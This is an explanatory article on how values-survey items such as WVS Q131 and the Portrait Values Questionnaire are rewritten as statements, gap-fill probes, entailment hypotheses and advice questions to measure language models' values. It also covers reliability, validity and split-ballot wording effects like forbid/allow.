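# What happens to value measurements when survey questions are rewritten as statements

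## What does a values survey measure, and what is an item made of?

Social scientists use values surveys to find out what people consider important in life, such as family, safety, tradition or success, and to compare the answers between countries and over time. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving these questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to describe the values the models express. They often rewrite a question as a statement, a sentence with a gap or a request for advice, and score the model's response. Whether the new version still measures the same thing depends on what the original question measured and which of its parts that measurement relied on.

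### From values to scores

Survey researchers use the word "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where almost any firm opinion can count as one. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which first appeared in 2003, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) lists six features of values on which theorists broadly agree. Values are beliefs tied to feelings. They concern desirable goals. They hold across situations, so a person who values honesty values it at work, in sport and among friends. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do, because most actions serve some values and work against others. For example, going to church may express tradition and conformity but leave a person with less pleasure and novelty.

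An attitude, by contrast, is about a particular object or situation. Schwartz objects that many surveys collect attitudes and infer values from them, which is risky because different values can lead to the same opinion. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be open-minded and tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

A value is a construct, which means that a questionnaire's designers cannot observe it directly and can only infer it from answers. Each answer is a response to an item, which is one question or statement together with its answer options.

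The World Values Survey (WVS) is the best-known source of such items. It began in 1981, has covered almost 120 societies, and interviews representative national samples with a standardized questionnaire. An eighth wave started in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. The questionnaire covers much more than values in Schwartz's sense. Respondents rate the importance of work and religion in their lives, but also report their health, their confidence in the police, how often they pray, and whether they have been the victim of a crime in the past year.

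Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is narrower and follows a theory of ten basic values. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and the respondent answers the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The question has respondents compare the portrait with themselves because Schwartz reasoned that this keeps their attention on what the portrait mentions. He thought that comparing themselves with the portrait would start them thinking about everything else they know about themselves. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the scale has four degrees of likeness and only two of unlikeness because pretests had shown that respondents use the positive side more.

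A 21-item version of the PVQ ran in the first eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, and its documentation at GESIS, a German institute for social science data, shows how answers become a score. Two portraits measure security. One describes a person who wants to live in secure surroundings and avoids danger, the other a person who wants a strong state that protects its citizens. The researcher reverses the codes so that 6 means "very much like me" and averages the two answers. To compare people or groups, the researcher then subtracts the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire:

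centred security score = mean of the 2 security items − mean of all 21 items

Suppose two people both average 5 on security. The first averages 4.2 over all 21 items, while the second identifies with nearly every portrait and averages 5.4. Subtracting each person's overall average from their security score gives +0.8 for the first and −0.4 for the second, so security ranks high among the first person's values and low among the second's. A researcher who uses only the two security items can't make this correction.

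### Q131, piece by piece

Item 131 of the World Values Survey's wave 7 questionnaire, in use from 2017, is "Could you tell me how secure do you feel these days?" Respondents can answer "very secure", "quite secure", "not very secure" or "not at all secure".

The stem is the question without its answers. "How secure" makes the answer a matter of degree without suggesting which degree, and "feel" makes it about the respondent's state of mind rather than crime statistics. "These days" sets a loose period. The stem names no place, but in wave 6 it ended "in your neighborhood", according to *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Of the Americans who answered in 2011, 28.8% felt very secure and 56% quite secure. In 2017 the figures were 12% and 53.2%, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), where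 the variable is still labelled "Secure in neighborhood". The surveys were six years apart, and the catalogue does not print the wording that Americans got in 2017, so the figures cannot show whether a change in wording contributed to the drop.

The answer options also carry meaning. Two are on the secure side and two on the insecure side, with no midpoint, so a respondent has to lean one way. Each option's meaning depends partly on the others, as "quite secure" is understood partly by its place below "very secure".

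An item also comes with instructions for the interviewer, which respondents never see. Interviewers must read each question exactly as written and in the given order, without rephrasing or explaining it. They may record "don't know" or a refusal, but they do not offer either. The fixed order matters because every respondent hears the same questions before a given item. Q131, for example, follows a block on immigration and opens a block on security, and the next question is about robberies, drug sales and street violence in the neighborhood.

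The last part of an item is its scoring rule. "Very secure" counts as 1 and "not at all secure" as 4, so a higher number means less security, and a researcher who misses this will report the opposite of the actual result.

Q131 records how secure a person feels, not how much that person values security. Somebody in a dangerous district may feel insecure and value safety above everything else. The PVQ's designers guarded against this confusion by telling translators that "secure surroundings" in the portrait means surroundings that are secure, not ones that feel so. A researcher who uses Q131 as evidence of how highly someone values security has therefore changed the construct before rewriting the item.

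*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) converts 253 WVS questions into statements, including "I feel very secure these days," which is derived from Q131. The statement keeps the question's topic and period but changes three other things.

- **The act.** Q131 calls for a report of how much. A statement calls for acceptance or rejection of something already worded.
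- **The alternatives in view.** The other three degrees have gone, unless the researcher shows their statements too. Jiang and colleagues do show them: in their task a model reads some of a real person's survey answers and then picks, from the full set of statements for another question, the one that this person chose. Other uses present each statement alone.
- **The degree.** The stem left it open. The statement fixes it at "very".

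The American figures for 2017 illustrate how much this could matter. If the same people had to agree or disagree with the bare statement and took "very" strictly, only the 12% would agree, and those who disagreed would include both people who feel quite secure and people who do not feel secure at all. If everyone who felt quite secure agreed despite the "very", agreement would reach 65%, with no change in how secure anyone felt. Experiments are needed to establish how real respondents behave, but the arithmetic shows why the share who agree with a statement does not translate directly into a share of answers to the question.

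### Reliability and validity

One standard for judging a measurement is reliability, which is how far repeated or parallel measurements give the same score. When students in Israel filled in the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, their security scores correlated at 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In Germany, with six weeks between sittings, the correlation was 0.70. Researchers also check whether items for the same value go together within one sitting. The short version does worse on this check, with an average that Schwartz puts at 0.57 on the usual index, where the maximum is also 1. He attributes this to having only two or three items per value and to choosing items that cover different sides of it. In the case of security, for example, a person can want safe streets but care little about a strong state.

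Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, give the example of a question meant to detect depression that actually measures anxiety. Such a question could still be perfectly reliable, because an anxious patient might give the same answer every week and lead the doctor to the same wrong conclusion each time.

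Some evidence about what the PVQ measures comes from comparing it with an older questionnaire that asks people to rate abstract values such as "social order" directly. Among Israeli students, security scores from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.67, and each correlated less strongly with every other value on the other questionnaire. This supports interpreting the PVQ score as a measure of how much these students valued security, but not of how safe they felt, because validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores rather than of the questionnaire itself.

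For the same reason, a questionnaire that is valid in one form may not be valid in another. Schwartz describes a case with a four-item list by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. When researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially, even though both options seemed to measure the same construct. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025), which Schwartz co-authored, presents a shortened successor to the 21-item PVQ and likewise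 warns that old and new scores are not directly comparable.

### Putting an item to a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in any given text. It produces text by choosing one word or fragment after another. Training on large collections of writing sets these probabilities, and further training turns the model into an assistant that answers requests.

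*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes two main ways to get a survey answer from a language model. A researcher can print the stem with lettered options, compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next fragment, and count the most probable letter as the answer. Or the researcher can let the model write freely and then sort the reply into one of the options, by searching for key words or using a second model. The two methods can give different answers for the same model and item. Ma and colleagues also propose studying attitudes, opinions and values together, whereas Schwartz carefully separates them. A value benchmark, meaning a fixed set of items and a scoring rule for describing a model's values, may therefore contain a good deal that Schwartz would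 not call values.

Researchers rewrite survey items partly for convenience. WVS respondents pick up to five desirable qualities for children from a list of eleven, then agree or disagree with opinions about working mothers, and later place themselves on a ten-point scale between two opposing views of the economy. Jiang and colleagues converted everything into statements because these formats vary so much. Another motive is to avoid refusals. A chatbot given Q131 may well reply, sensibly, that it has no feelings, which leaves nothing to score. Some researchers respond with prompts that force a choice, and others change the question. A third motive is realism, since in ordinary use people often ask chatbots for advice but rarely give them multiple-choice questions. These are good reasons to change an item, but they are not evidence that the changed item measures the same construct.

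### Three uses of a score

How much a change of wording matters depends on what somebody wants to do with the result.

One use of a values survey is to rank models, for instance to find out which of five chatbots puts the most weight on security. Rewriting the items can distort the scores without changing the ranking, for example by raising every model's score by the same amount. The ranking may change if models react differently to the new wording.

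Comparing a model with people is more demanding than comparing models with each other. To say that a model resembles Swedes more than Egyptians, a researcher compares its score on rewritten items with human answers to the originals. This requires measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same level of a construct give the same expected answer to both versions of an item. Even if rewriting shifts every model's score by the same amount, it distorts the comparison, because the human scores stay the same.

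The remaining use is to predict what a model will do when a user brings it a real problem. Faithfulness to the original question matters less here, because a loose paraphrase might predict behavior better than a close one. Researchers can find out only by comparing answers with behavior. Schwartz cites studies from some twenty countries that do this for people, linking value scores to voting, choice of university subject, consumer purchases and environmental behavior. All of these studies concern people who answered the human questionnaires, so a researcher who wants to predict a model's behavior from rewritten items has to gather new evidence.

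## How do benchmark builders turn survey questions into statements?

In 2022, many of the language models that researchers could download did not answer questions. Some filled gaps in sentences, and others estimated whether one sentence followed from another, so researchers had to rewrite survey questions to fit those tasks. Chatbots can now answer the questions directly, but researchers still rewrite them, mostly as statements, requests for advice and short scenarios.

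### Sentences with a gap

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested three multilingual models that had learned to restore a hidden word in a sentence. They converted 238 questions from the WVS and 24 from Geert Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing national cultures into statements with a blank. One of Hofstede's questions asks people to rate how important it would be, in choosing an ideal job, to have sufficient time for their personal or home life. The converted item is "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___."

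For each item, the researchers chose one word for either end of the original answer scale, in this case "important" and "unimportant". They then took the probability that the model assigned to each word in the gap and subtracted one logarithm from the other:

score = log P("important") − log P("unimportant")

If the model gives "important" a probability of 6% and "unimportant" 0.2%, the first word is 30 times as probable and the score is about 3.4. Probabilities of 0.6% and 0.02% produce the same score, because it depends only on the ratio. Other words that could fill the gap, such as "essential" or "rare", are not counted.

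The score measures how much better one word fits the gap than the other. This need not track how important anyone considers time at home, although the score looks like a measure of degree because it can take any value. The new sentence also loses the original question's focus on what mattered to the respondent in choosing a job. It is a general claim about home life, attributed to no one in particular.

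Word frequency also affects the score. "Important" is much more common than "unimportant", which raises the score whatever the rest of the sentence is about. This is harmless when a researcher compares two items that use the same pair of words in one language. But Arora and colleagues compared 13 languages, and the imbalance may be larger in some than in others.

The benchmark builders tried to make the scores more robust by adding synonyms for the answer words, but the sentence was rarely grammatical with a synonym in it. Some languages had no second word with the right meaning, and many synonyms were phrases, which don't fit in a gap that holds a single word.

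The WVS questions were harder to convert this way than Hofstede's because they come in many formats. For example, the survey asks people whether they have attended a peaceful demonstration, might do so or would never do so. The corresponding test sentence, which researchers call a probe, is "Attending peaceful demonstrations is something I have ___ done", with "always" or "never" in the blank. It has no option for people who have not demonstrated but might, and "always" was not one of the survey's answers. Another probe uses "ashamed" as the opposite of "proud" to be a citizen, which leaves out people who feel neither.

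Arora and colleagues left out two of the survey's thirteen categories, economic values and the postmaterialist index, because they saw no straightforward way to convert them without losing information. The postmaterialist items ask respondents to pick the most important goal from a list. The meaning of an answer depends partly on which goals the respondent passed over, and a pair of opposite words can't express that. One economic item still appears among the paper's sample probes, as "I ___ that competition is good", with "agree" and "disagree". The survey asks respondents to place themselves between the view that competition is good and the view that it is harmful, but the probe includes only the first view.

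The scoring rule changed too. Hofstede's formulas combine average answers to four questions. Power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power, is

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on. Arora and colleagues kept the weights but put differences of log-probabilities where the averages had been. For one model this produced a score of 154 for Pakistan on uncertainty avoidance and −105 for Turkey. These numbers are not in the same units as Hofstede's own country scores, so the researchers compared only the order of the countries.

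They did have human judges check one step, the machine translation of the probes from English. Native speakers of six languages rated a sample of 26 probes for faithfulness, and the average was 4.73 out of 5. The judges compared each translation with the English probe, but not with the original survey question.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) reused 237 of Arora and colleagues' probes on mT5, a different family of multilingual models, to find out how further training shifts the answers. They wanted to compare the models with people, but the models chose between two words, while the survey's respondents had chosen among several answers. They therefore merged the human answers, combining "very important" and "important" into one class and the two negative answers into another. As a result, a format designed for gap-filling models limited the detail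 in the human data.

### Claims to set beside a text

Models that compare two sentences need a different conversion. In a task called recognizing textual entailment, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2024) adapted this task to values in *Recognizing Value Resonance with Resonance-Tuned RoBERTa* and released the data as the World Values Corpus, which some of them had first described in 2022.

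The corpus contains 384 hypotheses that cover possible answers to 335 WVS questions. The researchers wrote some by restating an answer option and others by writing a new statement that they judged to contradict one. For example, the survey asks whether the basic meaning of religion is to make sense of life after death or of life in this world. One hypothesis states that religion "is more about making sense of life after death" than about this life, so a person accepts or rejects a comparison instead of choosing between two descriptions.

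The premises are short texts, mostly little stories, and each pair of premise and hypothesis has one of three labels. A hypothesis "resonates" with a premise if a person who believed the premise would most likely hold the hypothesis as a value. It "conflicts" if that person would most likely believe the opposite, and it is "neutral" if the person would probably have no position. Benkler and colleagues show how this differs from ordinary entailment with the example of a train passenger who says on the phone that they are quitting because they work too much to see their family. This entails, in the ordinary sense, that somebody is quitting a job. The hypothesis that work should not come before family resonates with the premise, even though the passenger never states it.

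There are 384 hypotheses for 335 questions, so if each question has at least one, at most 49 have more than one. Rewriting therefore usually reduces a four-step scale to a single claim, and the label "resonates" covers both mild and strong agreement.

The opposites that the researchers wrote themselves are new items, so human answers to the original items do not show how people would have responded to them. For example, one value the researchers mention is that men make better business executives than women. Someone who rejects this may think that women are better or that sex makes no difference. Survey respondents only had to disagree, but whoever writes the opposite has to choose one of these views.

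The biggest change is in who is speaking. In a survey, people answer for themselves, but here the label describes a text or its presumed author. That suits the study of folktales, one of the method's first uses. Benkler and colleagues also used the method to compare values predicted by language models with WVS data. They tested what happens when the hypothesis names the speaker. Their own model labeled 97% of the test pairs correctly with the bare statement, 96% when the statement began "The author believes", and 91% when it began "The text expresses that". A small drop is unsurprising because the model was trained on bare statements, but it shows that the wording around a claim can affect the result even when the claim stays the same.

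### First-person statements

Jiang and colleagues produced "I feel very secure these days" by merging the stem of Q131 with one of its answers. They did the same with every answer to each of their 253 questions, so Q131 became four statements, from "very secure" to "not at all secure". This yielded 929 statements, which they call "refined". They then grouped statements on the same side of an issue into a coarser "polar" set of 567. The average question has 3.7 refined statements and 2.2 polar ones.

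The refined set is the most faithful of the conversions described here, at least for short answer scales. It keeps all four degrees of security. The method can also handle the postmaterialist items that Arora and colleagues abandoned. The researchers turned each of the six questions into four statements, which they did not group further because one goal is not the negative of another.

Ten-point scales are harder to convert. Question 158 asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 10, that "science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier, and more comfortable". Jiang and colleagues reduced the ten points to four statements because, they argued, words cannot express such fine gradations and the extra detail would mostly be noise. It would indeed be hard to write a sentence that suits a 7 but not a 6. But ten points do not divide evenly among four statements, so some statements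 cover more of the scale than others. Whether a one-point change in a respondent's answer leads to a different statement depends on where the boundaries fall.

The polar set discards more detail. Question 142 asks how much people worry about losing their job or not finding one, and the refined answers are "very much", "a good deal", "not much" and "not at all". The polar set turns the first two into "I worry about losing my job or not finding a job" and the last two into a statement that the person is not worried, so it describes someone who worries a little as not worrying. Grouping works better for other items. The statement about going without enough food, for example, says "often or sometimes", so it remains true of everyone it covers.

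An invented example shows how much can disappear. Suppose that two groups of people answer the question about job worries, with 1 for "very much" and 4 for "not at all":

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very much | 40% | 10% |
| 2. A good deal | 10% | 40% |
| 3. Not much | 40% | 10% |
| 4. Not at all | 10% | 40% |
| **Mean** | **2.2** | **2.8** |
| **"I worry" after grouping** | **50%** | **50%** |

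Four times as many people in group A worry very much as in the other group, and the means differ by 0.6 on a scale with a range of 3. Grouping the answers makes the two groups identical. It can also create a difference between groups with the same mean. If a quarter of a third group gives each answer, its mean is 2.5 and 50% of its members count as worried. If a fourth group's answers split 0%, 60%, 30% and 10%, its mean is also 2.5, but 60% count as worried.

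Taking the mean also assumes that the step from "very much" to "a good deal" is equal to the step from "a good deal" to "not much", and respondents may not see it that way. Grouping matters little if people in every group spread themselves over the answers in similar ways, but a researcher can check this only with the ungrouped answers. Jiang and colleagues publish both sets and concede that standardized statements may oversimplify what people meant. Their main result, that models guess a person's answers correctly 55 to 65% of the time, comes from the polar set.

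Choenni and colleagues lose the same information when they merge the survey's middle answers into those at the ends of the scale, so groups A and B would look alike in their human data too. Arora and colleagues avoided this loss in the human data by rescaling each country's mean answer to run from 0 to 1. Group A would get 0.4 and group B 0.6, but the model's answer would still come from two words.

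Some current work keeps a graded scale. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses WorldValuesBench, a 2024 benchmark in which a model must answer a WVS question with a rating, given facts about the respondent. The researchers use only a small part of its test set, with 36 questions and three facts about each person (continent, education and type of residential area). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a separate project called the World Values Benchmark. It turns WVS items into prompts with balanced anchors, meaning labeled answers that do not favor either side, and records how a model's responses spread over them. In principle, such a benchmark could distinguish group A from group B. However, it covers old models, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which the project ran between December 2021 and November 2022.

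### Requests for advice

Chatbots made it possible to drop the answer options. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collected 44 psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ, Hofstede's questionnaire and several personality tests. The aim was to ask realistic questions and get fewer refusals. Its procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers turn every item into a first-person statement and note whether agreement counts for or against the value in question.
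2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, rewrites the statement as a yes-or-no question from "a confused person who is seeking advice". A "yes" has to mean the same as agreement with the statement.
3. The model under test answers freely, in at most 50 words.
4. GPT-4 Turbo reads the question and answer and rates how far the answer leans towards "yes", from 0 to 10.
5. If agreement counts against the value, the researchers subtract the rating from 10. They then average the ratings of all items for that value.

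The prompt for the second step includes Hofstede's item about home life as a worked example. It pairs the statement "It is important to have sufficient time for your personal or home life" with the question "Should I have sufficient time for my personal or home life?" The question drops the word "important", although importance is what people judged in Hofstede's original item. It is hard to imagine a sensible adviser answering "no" to the new question, because "sufficient" already means as much as one needs. When Hofstede asked people about an ideal job, they could answer that home life mattered only a little to them.

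Other examples change the item in different ways. "I find that establishing a consistent routine enables me to enjoy my life" reports a person's experience, but the rewritten item, "Will establishing a consistent routine enable me to enjoy my life?", asks for a prediction about somebody else. "I dislike unpredictable situations" describes a disposition, but "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" asks whether the disposition is a good one to have. A counselor who hates surprises might well advise a client to get used to them. Ren and colleagues found low scores for discomfort with ambiguity and for uncertainty avoidance and concluded that the models accept ambiguity, but the scores support the narrower conclusion that the models advise users to accept it.

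The narrower reading may be the one that matters for a chatbot, since its advice is what reaches people, but it fits some questionnaires in the collection less well than others. One poor fit is a 1971 rating scale meant to find out whether somebody has an anxiety disorder. All six models in the study scored between 2.6 and 3 out of 10 on it, which presumably means that they seldom recommend being anxious.

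Converting the PVQ also undoes part of its deliberate design. Schwartz had respondents compare another person with themselves, and the first-person statement removes that other person. The advice-seeking question then removes the respondent, because the model's answer is about what the user should do. Researchers who use the PVQ also subtract each respondent's overall average, while ValueBench reports the plain average for each value, so a model that tends to agree with most suggestions will score high on most values.

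The subtraction in the fifth step is meant to handle items where agreement counts against a value. If the answer to such an item gets an 8, the value gets a 2. If GPT-4 Turbo mistakenly reversed a statement's meaning when rewriting the question, the subtraction would produce the wrong score.

Ren and colleagues tested the rating step on 100 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 Turbo had rated one answer higher than the other. A master's student in sociology judged the pairs independently and agreed with the model in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, from a single judge, that the ratings put answers in a sensible order. The test did not check the rewriting of questions into statements. The researchers warn that this rewriting may have introduced noise and bias, even though psychologists had validated the original items with people.

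Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, list this approach among the methods in recent use, alongside the more common practice of giving models the questionnaire as a multiple-choice test. They take the conversion further in their own test, using GPT-4 Turbo to write ten everyday scenarios for each value question. For example, one question asks respondents how important family is in their life. In one of its scenarios, a character's spouse suggests that the spouse's elderly parents move in with them. The character either agrees and prepares a room or suggests an assisted living facility nearby. Models then rate the actions.

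The scenario is more concrete than the survey question, but it adds considerations such as money, space and how much care the parents need. Someone who puts family above everything could choose the facility because the parents would get better care there. A rating of the second action is therefore weaker evidence about the value of family than the pairing suggests. Having ten scenarios per question helps, as long as their complications differ.

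### Checking the rewrite

The most thorough attempt to build quality checks into a conversion comes from mental health research. In *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) converted three questionnaires, on anxiety, depression and "sense of coherence" (roughly, how far a person finds life understandable, manageable and meaningful). Like the World Values Corpus, their method uses entailment, but it keeps the answer scale.

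One of the 29 questions that Reuben and colleagues rewrote is "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?" Respondents answer it on a seven-point scale from never to always. The researchers first identified the word that expresses the stance, here "disappointed", and added words of similar meaning, such as "failed" and "deceived", and opposites, such as "helped" and "supported". They then split the question into a premise, "People whom I counted on disappointed me", and a hypothesis, "It always happened to me". Other versions of the hypothesis replace "always" with one of seven other frequency words. Combining all the words this way produced 1,408 prompts from the 29 questions.

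The model estimates how probable it is that the hypothesis follows from the premise. These raw estimates are not usable as they stand. In the printed example, "often" gets 0.94 with "disappointed" but also 0.90 with "supported", so the same model would seem to expect frequent disappointment and frequent support. Reuben and colleagues put this down to how common the words are in general. They correct for it by rescaling the estimates twice, first across the stance words and then across the frequency words. The score for a question is then

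score = sum of (rescaled estimate × weight of the frequency word) ÷ (number of stance words × number of frequency words)

where the sum runs over all combinations, and only stance words with the original meaning count.

After rescaling, the values for the eight frequency words sum to 1 for each stance word, so a model with no leaning would give each frequency word 0.125. In the example, "always" gets 0.1261 with "disappointed" and 0.1215 with "supported". This difference points towards pessimism, but it is tiny and becomes informative only when researchers compare many models. Reuben and colleagues compared 88 models and standardized the scores across them. A score can therefore show that one model is more pessimistic than another, but not that a model is pessimistic in the way a patient is.

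A panel of three researchers reviewed the phrasing before the prompts were used. Reuben and colleagues also describe failures to avoid. "Trustworthy people whom I count on always disappoint me" fails because "trustworthy" biases the answer. In "people whom I always counted on disappointed me", "always" describes the trust instead of the disappointment. Both sentences look so close to the original that a quick reading could miss the fault.

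To check the prompts, the researchers measured how similar each one was to the original question. They converted both into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared the vectors' directions. The average similarity was 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. They also tested whether synonyms gave similar results and opposites gave different ones. This held well on average but varied between models, and for one model the separation on the depression questionnaire was close to zero. They then tested whether questions from the same questionnaire agreed with each other, treating the 88 models as respondents. The usual index of this agreement was 0.71 for the anxiety questionnaire and 0.92 for the other two.

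These figures are evidence that the prompts are reliable, but they don't establish what the prompts measure. All the items in a questionnaire share the same frequency words and a similar structure. If a model reacts to "always" in a particular way, it will do so in every item, and the items will agree for that reason alone. Vector similarity doesn't establish what the prompts measure either, because two sentences about being let down can be close in meaning and still measure different things. The original question asks people to recall how often something happened, while the prompt tests how readily a model generalizes from one event to a pattern. Reuben and colleagues welcome this difference because, in their view, a pessimist also expects a single misfortune to recur.

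Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained seven models on 200 sentences with a depressive mood. Anxiety and depression scores rose, and sense of coherence fell. Training on hate speech, which is also negative in tone, had no significant effect on any of the three. This suggests the scores depend on something more specific than negative language. However, seven models is a small sample, and the effect of hate speech on sense of coherence was close to significant.

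A more direct check is to give the new items to people who also answer an established questionnaire. None of the five procedures includes this step, but *GYROval* (2026), which compares recent value benchmarks, lists one that does. That benchmark's designers kept an item only if people's responses to it correlated at 0.3 or more with the 21-item PVQ, in a study with 681 participants. A correlation of 0.3 is modest and leaves more than 90% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other, but the check does tie each item to human answers. The same comparison includes a benchmark with 3,000 machine-written dilemmas that do not derive from a values survey. Models choose between two actions in each dilemma, and their choices are used to rank 16 values. This benchmark has no original survey wording to preserve, so it also cannot rely on a survey's established validity.

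The following table shows what each of the five main procedures does to the parts of an item.

| Procedure | Stem | Options | Degree | Speaker | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a gap | Becomes an assertion with one word missing | Two opposite words | Lost; the score reflects how much better one word fits | Often nobody, sometimes an unnamed "I" | Difference between two log-probabilities |
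| Hypothesis for an entailment model | Becomes a claim that restates or contradicts an answer | Resonates, neutral or conflicts | Mostly lost, with one claim for most questions | The author of a separate text | One label for each pair of text and claim |
| First-person statement | Merges with each answer | A set of statements to choose from | Kept on short scales; ten points become four; the polar set keeps little more than the side | A survey respondent whose answers the model predicts | Share of correct predictions |
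| Advice-seeking question | Becomes "Should I...?" or sometimes "Will...?" | None; the model answers freely | Replaced by how far the advice leans towards "yes" | A user asks and the model advises | Another model's rating from 0 to 10, subtracted from 10 where needed, then averaged |
| Entailment prompt with stance words | Splits into an event and its frequency | Eight frequency words | Kept, as the estimated probability of each frequency | An "I" in an invented pair of sentences | Weighted average of rescaled estimates |

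## Do people answer a statement differently from a question?

People often answer a statement differently from a question, but the size of the difference varies greatly with the wording. Survey researchers have studied wording effects since the 1940s with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of the same question. Because the halves are random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Most of these experiments change a verb, an adjective or the alternatives offered, as benchmark builders do when they rewrite an item. Very few turn a question into a statement without changing anything else.

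### Four steps from question to answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and choose the answer option that best fits that judgment. Changing a question into a statement can affect any of these steps.

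People use the surrounding questions as clues to what a question is about. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of respondents favored the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favored it. The block had apparently led people to think the bill was an anti-inflation measure. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue. Q131 is asked at a particular point in a long interview, so researchers who present its statement version, "I feel very secure these days", by itself remove clues of this kind.

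Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to drawing a sample that overrepresents the beliefs that come to mind most easily, so a single loaded word can change what a person thinks of. In the judgment stage, the person weighs those beliefs, but sometimes no weighing is needed. For example, someone who believes that abortion is murder can immediately reject the statement "Abortion is not taking a life".

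A statement differs most obviously from Q131 at the reporting step. A person who decides they feel fairly safe can choose "quite secure" in the survey. If they have to accept or reject "I feel very secure" instead, they must also decide how strictly to take "very". People may also edit their answers at this step to stay consistent or to make a good impression.

In a later book with Lance Rips, the two researchers split the steps further. Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011) reports that interpretation includes representing the logical form of a question and identifying what information it seeks. Rewriting a question as a statement changes both. Tourangeau's *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) concludes that the account still generates useful research but needs supplementing, because people also treat an interview as a conversation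 and cut corners when they lack motivation.

### Forbidding and allowing

In the most famous wording experiment, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 75% said no to allowing the speeches but only 54% said yes to forbidding them. Not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, so the percentages should have matched. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures as 62% and 46%. Both pairs can be right if about one person in six had no opinion and the higher figures leave those people out.

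Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples from several countries, with over 6,000 participants, and named each participant's own country in the question. They first reported an enormous effect, but Klein's 2019 correction traced this to an error in one line of code. The corrected effect is 0.76, compared with 0.46 for Rugg's original, on a scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Even 0.76 may be too high. Applying the formula that reproduces comparable entries in the table to the test statistic printed beside it gives about 0.47, which would be almost exactly Rugg's result. Either way, the effect is real, since it was statistically significant in 81% of the samples, never in the opposite direction, and varied between samples no more than expected by chance.

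That stability applies to a single question about a single topic. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), Holleman pooled experiments on many topics and found that people are generally more willing to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow". Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) write in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that the average effect was large, but its size varied so much that some studies can be expected to show the reverse.

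One common explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people hesitate to endorse it. Hippler and Schwarz offered a more specific one in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. They attributed the gap to indifferent people, who answer no to both questions because they don't want to forbid a thing or come out in favor of allowing it. In Rugg's figures, for example, if nobody would say yes to both questions, 25% would allow the speeches, 54% would forbid them, and the remaining 21% would say no to both.

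Evidence is mixed for the resulting prediction that people with strong opinions are less affected. Holleman and colleagues cite one study in which the gap disappeared once researchers excluded indifferent people, another in which it was larger among people with intense attitudes, and an analysis by Holleman that found no relation between attitude strength and the gap.

Holleman also asked whether "forbid" and "allow" questions measure different attitudes or the same attitude expressed differently. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) examined this using correlations from two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups. If two wordings measure the same attitude, people who are more tolerant on one should also be more tolerant on the other, even if the average answers differ. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman concluded that respondents translate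 similar attitudes into different answers and that the two wordings are equally valid. On this view, the effect arises in the fourth step, reporting.

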